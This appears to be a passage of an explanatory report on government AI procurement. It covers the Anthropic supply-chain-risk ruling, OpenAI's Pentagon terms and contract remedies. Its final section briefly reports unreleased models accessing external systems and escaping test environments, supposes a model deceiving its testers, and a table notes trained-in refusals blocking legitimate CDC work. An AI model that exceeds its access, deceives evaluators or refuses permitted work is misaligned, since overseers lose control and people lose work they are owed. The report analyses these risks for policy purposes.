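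The same D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for the designation.

The D.C. Circuit majority's main step was deciding that a supply-chain risk doesn't require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so its commentary is partisan, but it gives page references for the quotations. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On those definitions,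 what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." A company that openly forbids certain uses of its product could therefore count as a supply-chain risk.

Henderson read the same list of verbs and concluded that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She warned that the majority's reading would make a supplier a risk whenever it was able and willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon considered too restrictive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued in dissent that Anthropic did fit the definition. That must be an error, since it contradicts her quoted words and her vote.

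Henderson has the stronger argument about the list. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" both describe hostile acts, and courts often read a general term like "otherwise manipulate" in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress's statements when it wrote the law also point to narrower threats than the majority's dictionary definitions do. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary," and "manipulate" is milder than "subvert," so a judge could reasonably infer that Congress wanted the newer law to reach further. Even so, extending the law to more culprits is a much smaller step than extending it to a published contract term.

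The two rulings don't formally conflict, because they interpret different laws, but they are harder to reconcile on the facts. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its bans, which leaves little it could "deny" during an operation. The D.C. Circuit majority deferred more to the Pentagon on what risks it could reasonably fear, including risks from later models.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it, because in three major cases since 2018 it had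 reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, even though Lin struck down the other designation.

The dispute has also made it more expensive for a vendor to insist on its terms. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if restored in full, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Smaller companies could not absorb such losses. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about discussing their disputes with the Pentagon publicly.

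The government's behavior was inconsistent with believing that Anthropic was a saboteur. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it.

### OpenAI's terms

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. It published excerpts from the contract the next day and revised some of them within days, after heavy criticism. OpenAI said its agreement protected against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Anthropic had wanted, and against automating certain high-stakes decisions. But the agreement allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, so the protection had to come from the law or from OpenAI's engineering.

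The contract's weapons term barred the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review some weapons. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a weapon that had passed its reviews could comply with both the directive and the contract, though Anthropic's ban would have covered it.

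The Pentagon also wrote the directive and can rewrite it. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time, and the published excerpt did cite the directive by date. But the phrase about "Department policy" has no date, and a court might read it as meaning whatever policy is in force.

Under the revised surveillance term, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ..." Another sentence extended the ban to deliberate tracking with personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers. This was an improvement because existing law restricts such purchases only loosely.

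OpenAI's wording covers deliberate abuse but may not cover surveillance that the Pentagon could call unintentional. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also relies on the word "intentionally." It forbids the government to intentionally target Americans, but agencies still collect many messages that Americans send to foreign targets, which lawyers call incidental collection. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map everyone connected to a foreign company, and the result includes files on 5,000 Americans. If the analyst was only interested in the company, the Pentagon could say that the surveillance was unintentional. This is close to the danger Amodei described, that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

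OpenAI's published excerpts don't specify who settles disagreements over words like these. The Pentagon will usually interpret them first, because it knows how it is using the model. OpenAI said that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would have to know about the breach and be willing to lose the customer, having just seen what happened to a competitor that refused the Pentagon's terms.

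OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a change to the contract. A rule about which organizations may have accounts is much easier to check than a rule about what they may use the service for, unless one agency runs requests for another, which is how San Francisco's police got around a ban.

### Control through the cloud

OpenAI put more emphasis on technical safeguards. It would provide the models only through the cloud, not for installation on devices such as drones. It would keep control of its own safety systems and keep employees with security clearances involved. It would also run classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests and answers for signs of forbidden use, which it said would let it check independently that its limits had not been violated.

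If this works as described, OpenAI can see how the customer uses the model and stop that use, which Anthropic could not. Running in the cloud doesn't make this possible unless the developer's own staff or software can examine the traffic. Claude Gov also ran on cloud providers' systems, but Anthropic couldn't see the prompts.

A classifier also has to infer a request's purpose from its text. A request to match two lists of names looks the same whether the names belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters, unless the lists show which. Rare violations are also hard to catch without many false alarms. Suppose the Pentagon sends a million requests a month and 100 of them are forbidden. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 10,100 flags, of which only 90 would be real. Cleared staff would have to review all the flags, and many would concern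 classified work that they might not know enough about to judge.

Keeping the model off devices makes it harder to put inside a weapon that must work without a connection, but it doesn't stop a model in a data center from choosing targets for other software to attack. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in early March. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can't test his claim or OpenAI's because the system runs on classified networks.

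The Pentagon's choice of supplier fits poorly with its stated fear of outside control. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during an operation, though Anthropic could not do so. The Pentagon then signed with OpenAI, which publicly claimed continuing control over the safety systems around its models. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had accepted the principle of all lawful uses, which suggests the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic's claim to set its own limits than to a supplier's technical power to apply them.

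### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft is the clearest example of a large vendor enforcing its terms against a government customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The recordings came from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank.

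Microsoft opened a review, which it said relied on its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, without looking at the customer's data. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, such as the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions used by a unit of the ministry. Smith wrote that the company does "not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians."

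Microsoft could act because it ran the service. It could see storage and spending records without reading the files, and it could switch off an account without the customer's help. Anthropic could do neither with an installed copy of Claude Gov. But Microsoft, too, had failed to notice the problem by itself. In May 2025 it said an earlier review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, and admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Journalists supplied the evidence, and employees had been protesting for months.

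The result was also limited. Microsoft kept selling other services to the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. A seller that withdraws a service ends its own part in a practice, but the customer may continue the practice with another supplier.

The main kinds of limit compare as follows.

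| Limit | What the vendor needs to make it work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy in the contract | Someone to report a breach | The vendor may never find out, as with Claude Gov |
| Refusals trained into the model | Nothing after delivery | Blocks some legitimate work, as at the CDC |
| Classifier that the vendor runs | Access to the customer's requests | Can't see purposes, and wrongly flags many harmless requests |
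| Cutting off a hosted service | Control of the account | The customer can move elsewhere, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to |

### Who should decide

The case for giving the government a free hand goes roughly like this:

1. Voters choose the officials who command the military, and Congress and the courts can check them. Nobody elects the executives of an AI company.
2. A usage policy stricter than the law lets those executives overrule lawful decisions.
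3. The military needs the tools it relies on to keep working, and a supplier with its own red lines might withdraw or change them at a bad moment.
4. So the government should buy AI only on terms that allow every lawful use.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology staying in the supply chain while reserving control over lawful military uses.

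The claim about elected officials is hard to dispute, but whether a usage policy overrules them depends on the market. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and if so, its refusal deprived him of one product. A refusal would be more like a veto if every frontier lab imposed the same ban, or if one lab's model were far better than the rest. The worry about interruption was wrong for models already installed on the Pentagon's systems, but it is reasonable for vendor-hosted services and the supply of later models.

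Even if all of this is right, it justifies buying from another vendor, not penalizing a company for declining. A Lawfare commentary on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this point, arguing that the government can leave a vendor through ordinary procurement law, without extraordinary powers.

The vendor's case starts from different facts:

1. A developer learns from training and testing where its model fails.
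2. Some uses are beyond what the model can do reliably, and in a few of them a mistake would be disastrous.
3. A company may refuse business, including the government's.
4. So it may sell its model for most uses and withhold it for a few.

The argument that a vendor knows its own model best is strongest for autonomous weapons. Amodei claimed that Claude wasn't reliable enough for them, and Anthropic probably knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. But the Pentagon knows more about weapons and tests models on the kinds of task it has in mind, so the two would do better to share results than to defer to each other. If a later model passed demanding tests, Anthropic would need a different reason to keep the ban.

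The main objection to surveillance, by contrast, is that the law has too many gaps, which AI would let the government exploit. Anthropic may be right about this, but its knowledge of Claude doesn't give it special authority on how much the state should know about its citizens. Another vendor could use the same freedom to set limits and forbid agencies from using its model to enforce tax or pollution laws. People who support Anthropic's bans would have to accept that vendor's right to set its own.

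However, a vendor is free to refuse business whether or not its reasons are good. A company can prohibit the use of its model for pollution enforcement just as it can for mass surveillance, and in either case the government's remedy is to find another supplier. That remedy works only if the government doesn't depend on a single model.

Jessica Tillipman prefers legislation to bilateral deals, which leads to a third view, that neither side should settle these questions by contract. Events in the last week of February fit her argument. Within hours, the Pentagon blacklisted one company for insisting on two bans and signed a contract with another, OpenAI, which claimed the deal protected against the same two dangers. The public learned some of the deal's terms only because OpenAI chose to publish them, and the terms changed within days.

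A statute could apply the same limits to the Pentagon whichever company's model it used. Someone would still have to notice violations, but inspectors general and congressional committees have security clearances and legal powers that Anthropic never had, and they could ask how the military was using a model without being labeled a supply-chain risk. However, Congress is slow, and it might pass weaker limits than a determined vendor would demand, or none. Until Congress acts, a vendor that wants limits can only offer them in its contract and accept that the Pentagon may buy from a competitor.

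## Suspension, termination and penalties

A government that finds a vendor breaking a contract can use only the remedies that the contract and the law provide, and most of them also have drawbacks for the government.

### Seven remedies

| Remedy | What it means | Cost to the vendor | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld payment | The buyer keeps back some or all of the fee | Lost cash until it fixes the problem | Interest if it had no right to withhold |
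| Notice and time to cure | The buyer describes the failure in writing and sets a deadline | The repair | More weeks with a faulty system |
| Suspension of use | The buyer switches the system off but keeps the contract | Embarrassment, and fees if the contract stops them | Staff lose the tool |
| Termination for convenience | The buyer ends the contract without alleging a breach | Profit on the remaining work | Payment for work done and reasonable closing costs |
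| Termination for cause | The buyer ends the contract because the vendor broke it | Liability, and a default to disclose in later bids | Proving the breach, perhaps in court |
| Indemnity | The vendor covers the buyer's losses from other people's claims | The claims, up to any cap | Little, if the vendor can pay |
| Exclusion | The government bars the vendor from new contracts | Its government sales for a period | Fewer suppliers to choose from |

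When the government ends a contract for convenience, the federal regulation's rules on ending contracts, *Part 49* (2025), require the vendor to submit a settlement proposal listing what the government owes it. The vendor can't claim profit on work it never did. Commercial contracts use a simpler formula with much the same result. Normally only the government can end a contract for convenience, but the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *552.238-79 Cancellation* (2019) lets either side cancel a GSA Schedule contract on 30 days' notice.

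Termination for cause gets the buyer more money, but the vendor can challenge it in court. If the court finds that the vendor had not defaulted, it usually treats the termination as one for convenience, and the government pays accordingly. An official who only wants to get rid of a bad chatbot therefore has good reason to terminate for convenience, which requires no proof of default. The vendor then owes no decommissioning costs and has no default to disclose, so the next agency may buy the same chatbot without learning about the problems.

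The standard federal default clause gives vendors ten days or more to cure most failures, which is rarely enough to retrain a model. A vendor will probably instead add a filter that catches the questions the agency complained about. A cure notice should therefore require the system to pass a test on new questions.

GSA's June draft set no deadline for repairs and left each contracting officer to fill in the cap on decommissioning costs. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that bidders could not price the risk without knowing the cap. It asked for a standard cap and a repair period of 30 or 60 days. GSA's final clause contains a standard cap.

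The harshest remedy is to exclude a company from new federal contracts. *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation calls a temporary exclusion during an investigation "suspension" and a longer one, generally up to three years, "debarment." Agencies may use either only to protect the government, not to punish the company. The company gets notice and a chance to respond, and agencies may let its existing contracts continue. Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk was made under different laws.

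### Perform now, claim later

Standard federal contracts usually require a vendor to keep working while a dispute is pending, even if it thinks the government has broken the contract. A vendor that stops and turns out to be wrong is in default.

Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, a vendor can send the contracting officer a written claim, which it must certify if the sum is over $100,000. The officer has 60 days to decide or, on a claim over that amount, to say when the decision will come. A vendor that loses can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.

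The rule works well for its purpose, which is to keep a quarrel over an invoice from shutting down a public service, but it works badly for use restrictions. If a developer sells an agency a model on condition that nobody uses it to score asylum claims, and the agency does so anyway, the developer must generally keep supplying the model and claim damages later. But if the agency has paid every bill, the developer may have no financial loss to claim. Tillipman makes the broader point that the vendor's remedy is usually money and comes after the contested use.

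The Contract Disputes Act doesn't cover other transaction agreements. The parties may copy the Act's procedures into their agreement but don't have to, and their rights to stop work, end the agreement or appeal depend on what they negotiated. OpenAI didn't say which kind of agreement it had signed with the Pentagon, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have to keep the service running during a dispute.

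### What it costs to leave

Suppose an agency places a two-year, $4 million order for a benefits assistant, discovers a serious breach after one year, and ends the order for cause. The vendor owes at most $1 million for decommissioning under GSA's 25% cap. The costs below are invented but plausible.

| Cost of leaving | Agency's cost | Vendor owes for decommissioning |
|---|---|---|
| Decommissioning: exporting records, removing connections to other systems | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 |
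| Choosing, installing and testing a replacement | $1,500,000 | $0 |
| Retraining 2,000 staff for eight hours at $60 an hour | $960,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$3,660,000** | **$1,000,000** |

The agency has to cover $2.66 million itself. Removing the cap would save it only another $200,000, because most of the expense isn't for decommissioning. Under the ordinary default rules, it could also claim the extra cost of buying a replacement, but it would have to prove the amount and might wait years for the money.

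With 12 months left, leaving the contract saves an agency money only if the breach costs it more than about $222,000 a month. With six months left, the breach would have to cost about $443,000 a month, more than two and a half times the monthly fee. Late in a contract, an agency is nearly always better off letting it expire, as Chicago did with ShotSpotter.

The decision to terminate also depends on whose losses the agency counts. Say the assistant's wrong answers cost the agency $40,000 a month in staff time and cost residents $300,000 a month in missed benefits. Over the remaining year the total harm is $4.08 million, so the public would be better off if the agency ended the contract. The agency's own share is only $480,000, so its budget office would prefer to keep it.

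A fee reduction can make this worse. If the contract takes 30% off the bill for each failed month, the agency saves $50,000 a month and spends $40,000 on corrections. It is $10,000 a month better off than if the assistant had worked, and the residents have gained nothing.

These calculations cover costs and harm only until the order ends. An agency that plans to switch vendors at that point will have to pay for a replacement and retraining in a year anyway, so leaving early costs it much less than the table shows. An agency that expects to renew should also count the harm in later years, which strengthens the case for leaving. An official with a one-year budget has little reason to make either correction.

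### Getting the work back

Much of the cost of leaving a vendor comes from lock-in, the accumulated reasons a customer can't easily switch. The most familiar reason is data formats, because a customer may own all the records in a system and still be unable to use them anywhere else.

In June 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that the New York Police Department was canceling its contract with Palantir and moving to Cobalt, a system built partly from IBM products. The department had used Palantir's software since 2012 to connect records such as arrests, license plates and parking tickets. The department owned the raw records, but the two sides disagreed over the analysis, meaning the connections between people, cars and places that officers had drawn with the software's help. According to BuzzFeed's sources, the police wanted the analysis in a standard format that Cobalt could read, and Palantir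 objected that providing it would expose its intellectual property.

Palantir's objection had some merit, because the structure that links each person to a car may reveal how its software organizes information. But a list of names is useless without that structure, so if the vendor keeps it, a customer that leaves loses years of its own employees' work. The contract's drafters have to settle at the start who gets the structure, while the vendor still wants the sale.

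GSA's June draft required vendors to export government data, including users' interaction history, in open or standard formats, with enough information about the data's structure to move it to another service. It barred extra charges that materially hindered the move. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that the structural information could reveal trade secrets, and that vendors should be able to rely on their ordinary export tools and charge for anything more.

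The Coalition's proposal to limit the structural information to whatever makes the exported data usable seems a fair compromise. Its position on charges is weaker, because a vendor that can set exit charges after the customer has decided to leave has a strong incentive to set them high. The two sides could agree on the charges in the contract.

The vendor's duty to delete government data at the end of the contract protects privacy, but an agency that discovers a faulty export after the deletion has lost its records for good. A city could write:

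> On expiry or termination for any reason, the Contractor shall keep the service running for up to 120 days at the current monthly price. It shall deliver all City records, including notes and links between records, in a documented open format, at no further charge. Once a year during the term, the City may load a full export into another system as a test. The Contractor shall delete nothing until the City confirms in writing that the final export works.

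The yearly test matters most, because it shows whether the city can leave while it still has time to complain.

### A customer that could not stop

No export clause covers behavioral lock-in (the prompts and habits staff build around one tool) or the need to repeat safety tests on a new system.

The Pentagon's use of Claude is a recent example. The military was reportedly still using the model in operations in Iran on the day the Pentagon announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that Claude was proposing targets there through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Post also reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

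A buyer that regards a product as dangerous would normally use its right to suspend it at once. The Pentagon probably got six months to phase out Claude because a military campaign depended on it. That dependence also limited the vendor, because its threat to withdraw would have had little effect if the government was prepared to compel supply.

The behavior of civilian agencies is weaker evidence of lock-in. The new Claude discount that Wilkinson reported came eight months after the president's order to stop using Anthropic's products, but by then the federal court in California had ruled against the government. Agencies may simply have wanted a good model at a lower price.

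### The False Claims Act

The federal False Claims Act punishes vendors far more severely than most contracts do. Congress passed it during the Civil War to deal with fraudulent suppliers, and it applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or makes a false statement material to such a claim. The penalty is three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim.

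Suppose the vendor of the benefits assistant sent 12 monthly invoices, certifying in each that the system had passed an accuracy test it had failed. If the government's loss was $500,000, the vendor would owe $1.5 million plus at least $168,000 in penalties. GSA's $1 million cap would not limit this amount, because the cap covers only decommissioning costs.

The law also helps with detection. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, usually 15% to 25% if the Justice Department takes over the case. Cybersecurity settlements show how this works:

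- **ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace** agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, the government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies billed for work while knowing that they had not met security requirements. They had allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and failed to write and update required security plans. Their former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million.
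- **Honeywell Aerospace** agreed in September 2026 to pay $2,042,518. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) says the case concerned one network that allegedly fell short of the NIST SP 800-171 standard from April 2020 through December 2023. A former employee brought the case and receives $375,823.
- **MORSECORP**, whose posted security score was wrong by 246 points, paid $4.6 million in 2025.
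- **Illumina**, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in 2025. The government alleged that it had sold agencies machines with software vulnerabilities while claiming that the software met security standards.

Illumina is the closest parallel to AI, because the allegation concerned the product rather than the company's own network. The Justice Department also contended that the claims were false whether or not any hacker had exploited the flaws. On that theory, an agency could act on a false safety certificate before a chatbot hurt anyone. But Illumina settled, so no court ruled on the theory. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, also settled, without admitting liability. It says that by that October it had fixed the problems, which had allegedly lasted about six years.

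### Could a false safety promise count?

A false-statement case about AI would need a statement specific enough to be false. "We take safety seriously" is too vague, and so is a promise of "reasonable efforts" unless the vendor made none. "The installed model answered 285 of 300 test questions correctly" is specific enough. Because AI has no standard checklist like the one for cybersecurity, the contract has to specify which facts the vendor must certify.

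The government must then show that the vendor knew its claim was false. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth count as knowledge, and the government need not prove an intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the company believed when it made the claim, even if its lawyers can later find a reasonable reading of the rules that would excuse it. A vendor would struggle to deny knowledge if its internal tests showed refusals of dangerous requests falling from 98% to 91% and it certified that its guardrails had not weakened. A vendor that never ran the comparison has a better defense, unless it signed a statement that implied it had.

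An integrator that honestly repeats a developer's false statement probably lacks the knowledge required for liability, but the law also covers anyone who causes someone else to submit a false claim. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, prime contractors demonstrate compliance partly through attestations from subcontractors. A developer that signs a false attestation could be liable if the integrator relies on it to bill the government, even if the developer has no contract with the government.

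Materiality is harder to prove. A false statement is material only if it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this standard demanding in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about a clinic that billed Medicaid for counseling by unqualified staff. Labeling a requirement a condition of payment in the contract is not enough to make it material. If the government pays in full knowing that the vendor broke the requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

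An agency that tolerates a breach can damage a later fraud case, because a history of full payment suggests that the agency didn't care much about the breach. Even a non-waiver clause like San Francisco's can't change that. This applies to cities too, because California and several other states have their own false-claims laws. A benefits office that knows its chatbot is failing but can't do without it should at least object in writing and withhold part of the fee.

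### Who decides to act

The people who notice a vendor's failure can rarely penalize the vendor themselves. Caseworkers may see a chatbot's wrong answers, but only a contracting officer can terminate a federal contract, and a separate agency official decides whether to exclude the vendor from future contracts. The Justice Department decides whether to join a whistleblower's lawsuit. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone, though the department can ask the court to dismiss the case.

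None of these officials gains much by acting. The manager who chose the vendor would have to admit a mistake and run the office without the tool. The contracting officer would take on a dispute that could last years, often while managing many other contracts. The extra damages and penalties under the False Claims Act go to the Treasury rather than to the office that received the bad service. By contrast, ILC's former cybersecurity director had a $2.35 million incentive to come forward.

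The Justice Department has more lawyers and more distance from the vendor, but it follows the priorities of the administration in power. It has used the False Claims Act against cybersecurity failures since 2022, and Law360's *DOJ's Deloitte, Lockheed DEI Deals Stress Whistleblower Role* describes recent settlements over the two contractors' diversity programs, in cases that also began with whistleblowers. The department could use the same law against false AI safety test results, or leave those cases to whistleblowers and their lawyers if AI safety were not a priority.

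The FAR Council has also proposed rewriting the termination rules as part of its wider overhaul of federal purchasing, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*. Simpler rules could lower the legal cost of ending a contract, but an agency would still have to pay for a replacement and retraining.

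## What a purchase contract cannot reach at a frontier lab

A contracting officer's remedies apply only to what the government has bought. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during the company's internal cyber tests. No government had bought that model, so even an agency with a perfect contract for ChatGPT would have had no breach to act on.

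People who doubt that contracts can secure safety at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, can build their case from five premises:

1. Some serious risks arise while a lab trains a model, uses it internally or sells it to other customers.
2. A purchase contract governs only the product the buyer receives.
3. Governments depend on a few suppliers and provide a modest share of those suppliers' revenue.
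4. Models change faster than contract terms.
5. Contract remedies come after the harm and may be small beside it.

If all five are true, even a well-drafted contract leaves the worst risks alone. Some of them are much stronger than others.

### Risks that have no customer

Evidence that serious risks arise before any sale grew quickly in 2026. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The release also attacks the Trump administration, but OpenAI has acknowledged its own August incident.

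For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models so that METR could assess the risk of AI agents acting against the company's wishes inside its own systems. A lab's staff may use such a model for months before any agency can order it, and the lab may never sell it.

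A government's contract also doesn't cover the vendor's sales to other customers. If someone with a consumer account gets a model's help making a weapon, a city whose benefits chatbot runs on the same model has no claim under its contract.

But training also shapes the product governments buy. A model that learned to deceive its testers can still do so after delivery, and a buyer's own tests can miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. A buyer therefore has a practical reason to ask how a lab trained the model, and that reason matters in court.

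### How much the government's business is worth

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualized revenue was above $20 billion at the end of 2025. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI had a ceiling of $200 million. If the Pentagon had spent all of that in one year, the money would have been about 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Anthropic's agreement had the same ceiling but ran for two years, as Tillipman notes, so it averaged at most $100 million a year.

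State contracts are far smaller. The Federation of American Scientists calculated a median value of about $1 million from a dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts. A lab would need 200 contracts of that size, all paid in one year, to match the Pentagon's ceiling. Many of the contracts in the dataset went to companies other than frontier labs.

These figures understate the government's influence. Agencies also pay for models through Palantir, Microsoft and other platforms, and many of a lab's private customers work for the government too. That is why Anthropic expected the Pentagon's measures against it to cost billions of dollars. But those expected losses came from a threat to Anthropic's other customers, whereas under an ordinary purchasing term a lab risks losing only the government's own business.

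A simple model shows what that business can buy. A lab that cares only about money will keep a promise when the cost of keeping it is less than the expected loss from breaking it:

*C < q × L*

Here *C* is the cost of compliance, *q* is the chance that the government detects a breach and acts on it, and *L* is what the lab then loses. If a contract is worth $200 million to the lab and the government would catch and punish a breach half the time, the expected loss from a breach is $100 million. The lab would accept an outside evaluator at a cost of $10 million, but it would not delay a new model at a cost of $500 million (both costs are invented). Purchasing power is therefore better suited to securing cheap measures, such as access for evaluators and prompt notice of incidents, than to making a lab slow down. A lab that also fears bad publicity has a larger *L*, so the model somewhat understates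 its incentive to comply.

Dependence on a few suppliers affects *q*, because an agency that can't replace a model is unlikely to cancel it. How much the government depends on a supplier varies with what it wants. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to expect at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, likewise argued that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unconstrained AI elsewhere. The government can therefore find another supplier if it wants fewer limits, but if it wants more safety, it can do so only if several labs would accept its terms.

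### Terms that go out of date

GSA's AI clause took effect more than seven months after its first draft, and some state contracts run for a decade. A drafter can largely keep a contract current by tying duties to events rather than to named models. The hypothetical city's contract, for example, requires a new acceptance test after any change to the chatbot.

A clause promising that a vendor's models "will remain under human control" would be even harder to define and enforce than one promising "accurate answers," because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

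An agency could write a lab's own safety framework into the contract, but the lab may later change that framework. OpenAI conceded in August that its framework was outdated and began rewriting it, according to eWeek. Fixing the July version in a contract would hold the company to rules it had already found inadequate, while adopting the framework "as amended" would let the company rewrite its own duties. The agency could instead make the July version a minimum, so that the lab could add protections freely but would need the agency's consent to remove any.

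### Remedies that arrive late

Contract disputes often take months or years, and canceling a contract doesn't undo harm already done. The vendor may also owe little money. GSA caps the decommissioning costs a vendor owes, and those costs cover removing the product, not any damage it did. If an unreleased model breaks into a bank, the bank can't use a federal agency's contract to recover its losses.

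Some contract remedies do work early, however. A buyer that refuses to accept a chatbot until it passes a test prevents some harm, and GSA's right to suspend use "at any time" can limit the rest. Public law often acts late too. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That suit also followed the harm, but the state didn't need to be OpenAI's customer to bring it.

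### Company-wide conduct as a condition of sale

The best reply to the whole argument is that a purchase contract doesn't have to stop at the product. A government can refuse to buy from a company unless the company behaves in a certain way everywhere. A contract with a frontier lab might include this:

> The Contractor shall give an independent evaluator continuing access to its most capable models, including models it has not released or sold to the Government. The evaluator shall publish its conclusions and disclose whether the Contractor removed evidence. The Contractor shall notify the Agency within 48 hours if any of its models gains unauthorized access to an outside system.

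This clause would have covered OpenAI's August incident, though the agency had not bought the model involved.

Federal purchasing has included conditions like this for decades. From 1965 until January 2025, an executive order barred federal contractors from discriminating against workers, including those whose jobs were unrelated to government contracts. Section 889 of a 2018 defense law bars agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain Chinese telecom equipment, even if they use none of it in their federal work. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, CMMC, also applies to the supplier rather than what it sells, but covers only the systems that handle protected information.

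A purchase contract does not have to be limited to the delivered product. Officials need legal authority to go further, though, and American courts have disagreed about how much authority officials have.

### What a president may require of contractors

A president's general authority over purchasing comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. It lets the president set policies to make federal purchasing economical and efficient.

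Courts once read the economy and efficiency requirement generously. In 1978 President Carter ordered companies with contracts above $5 million to certify that they followed his voluntary wage and price guidelines. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld the order because slower price rises would probably save the government money, which gave the condition a close enough connection, or nexus, to economy and efficiency.

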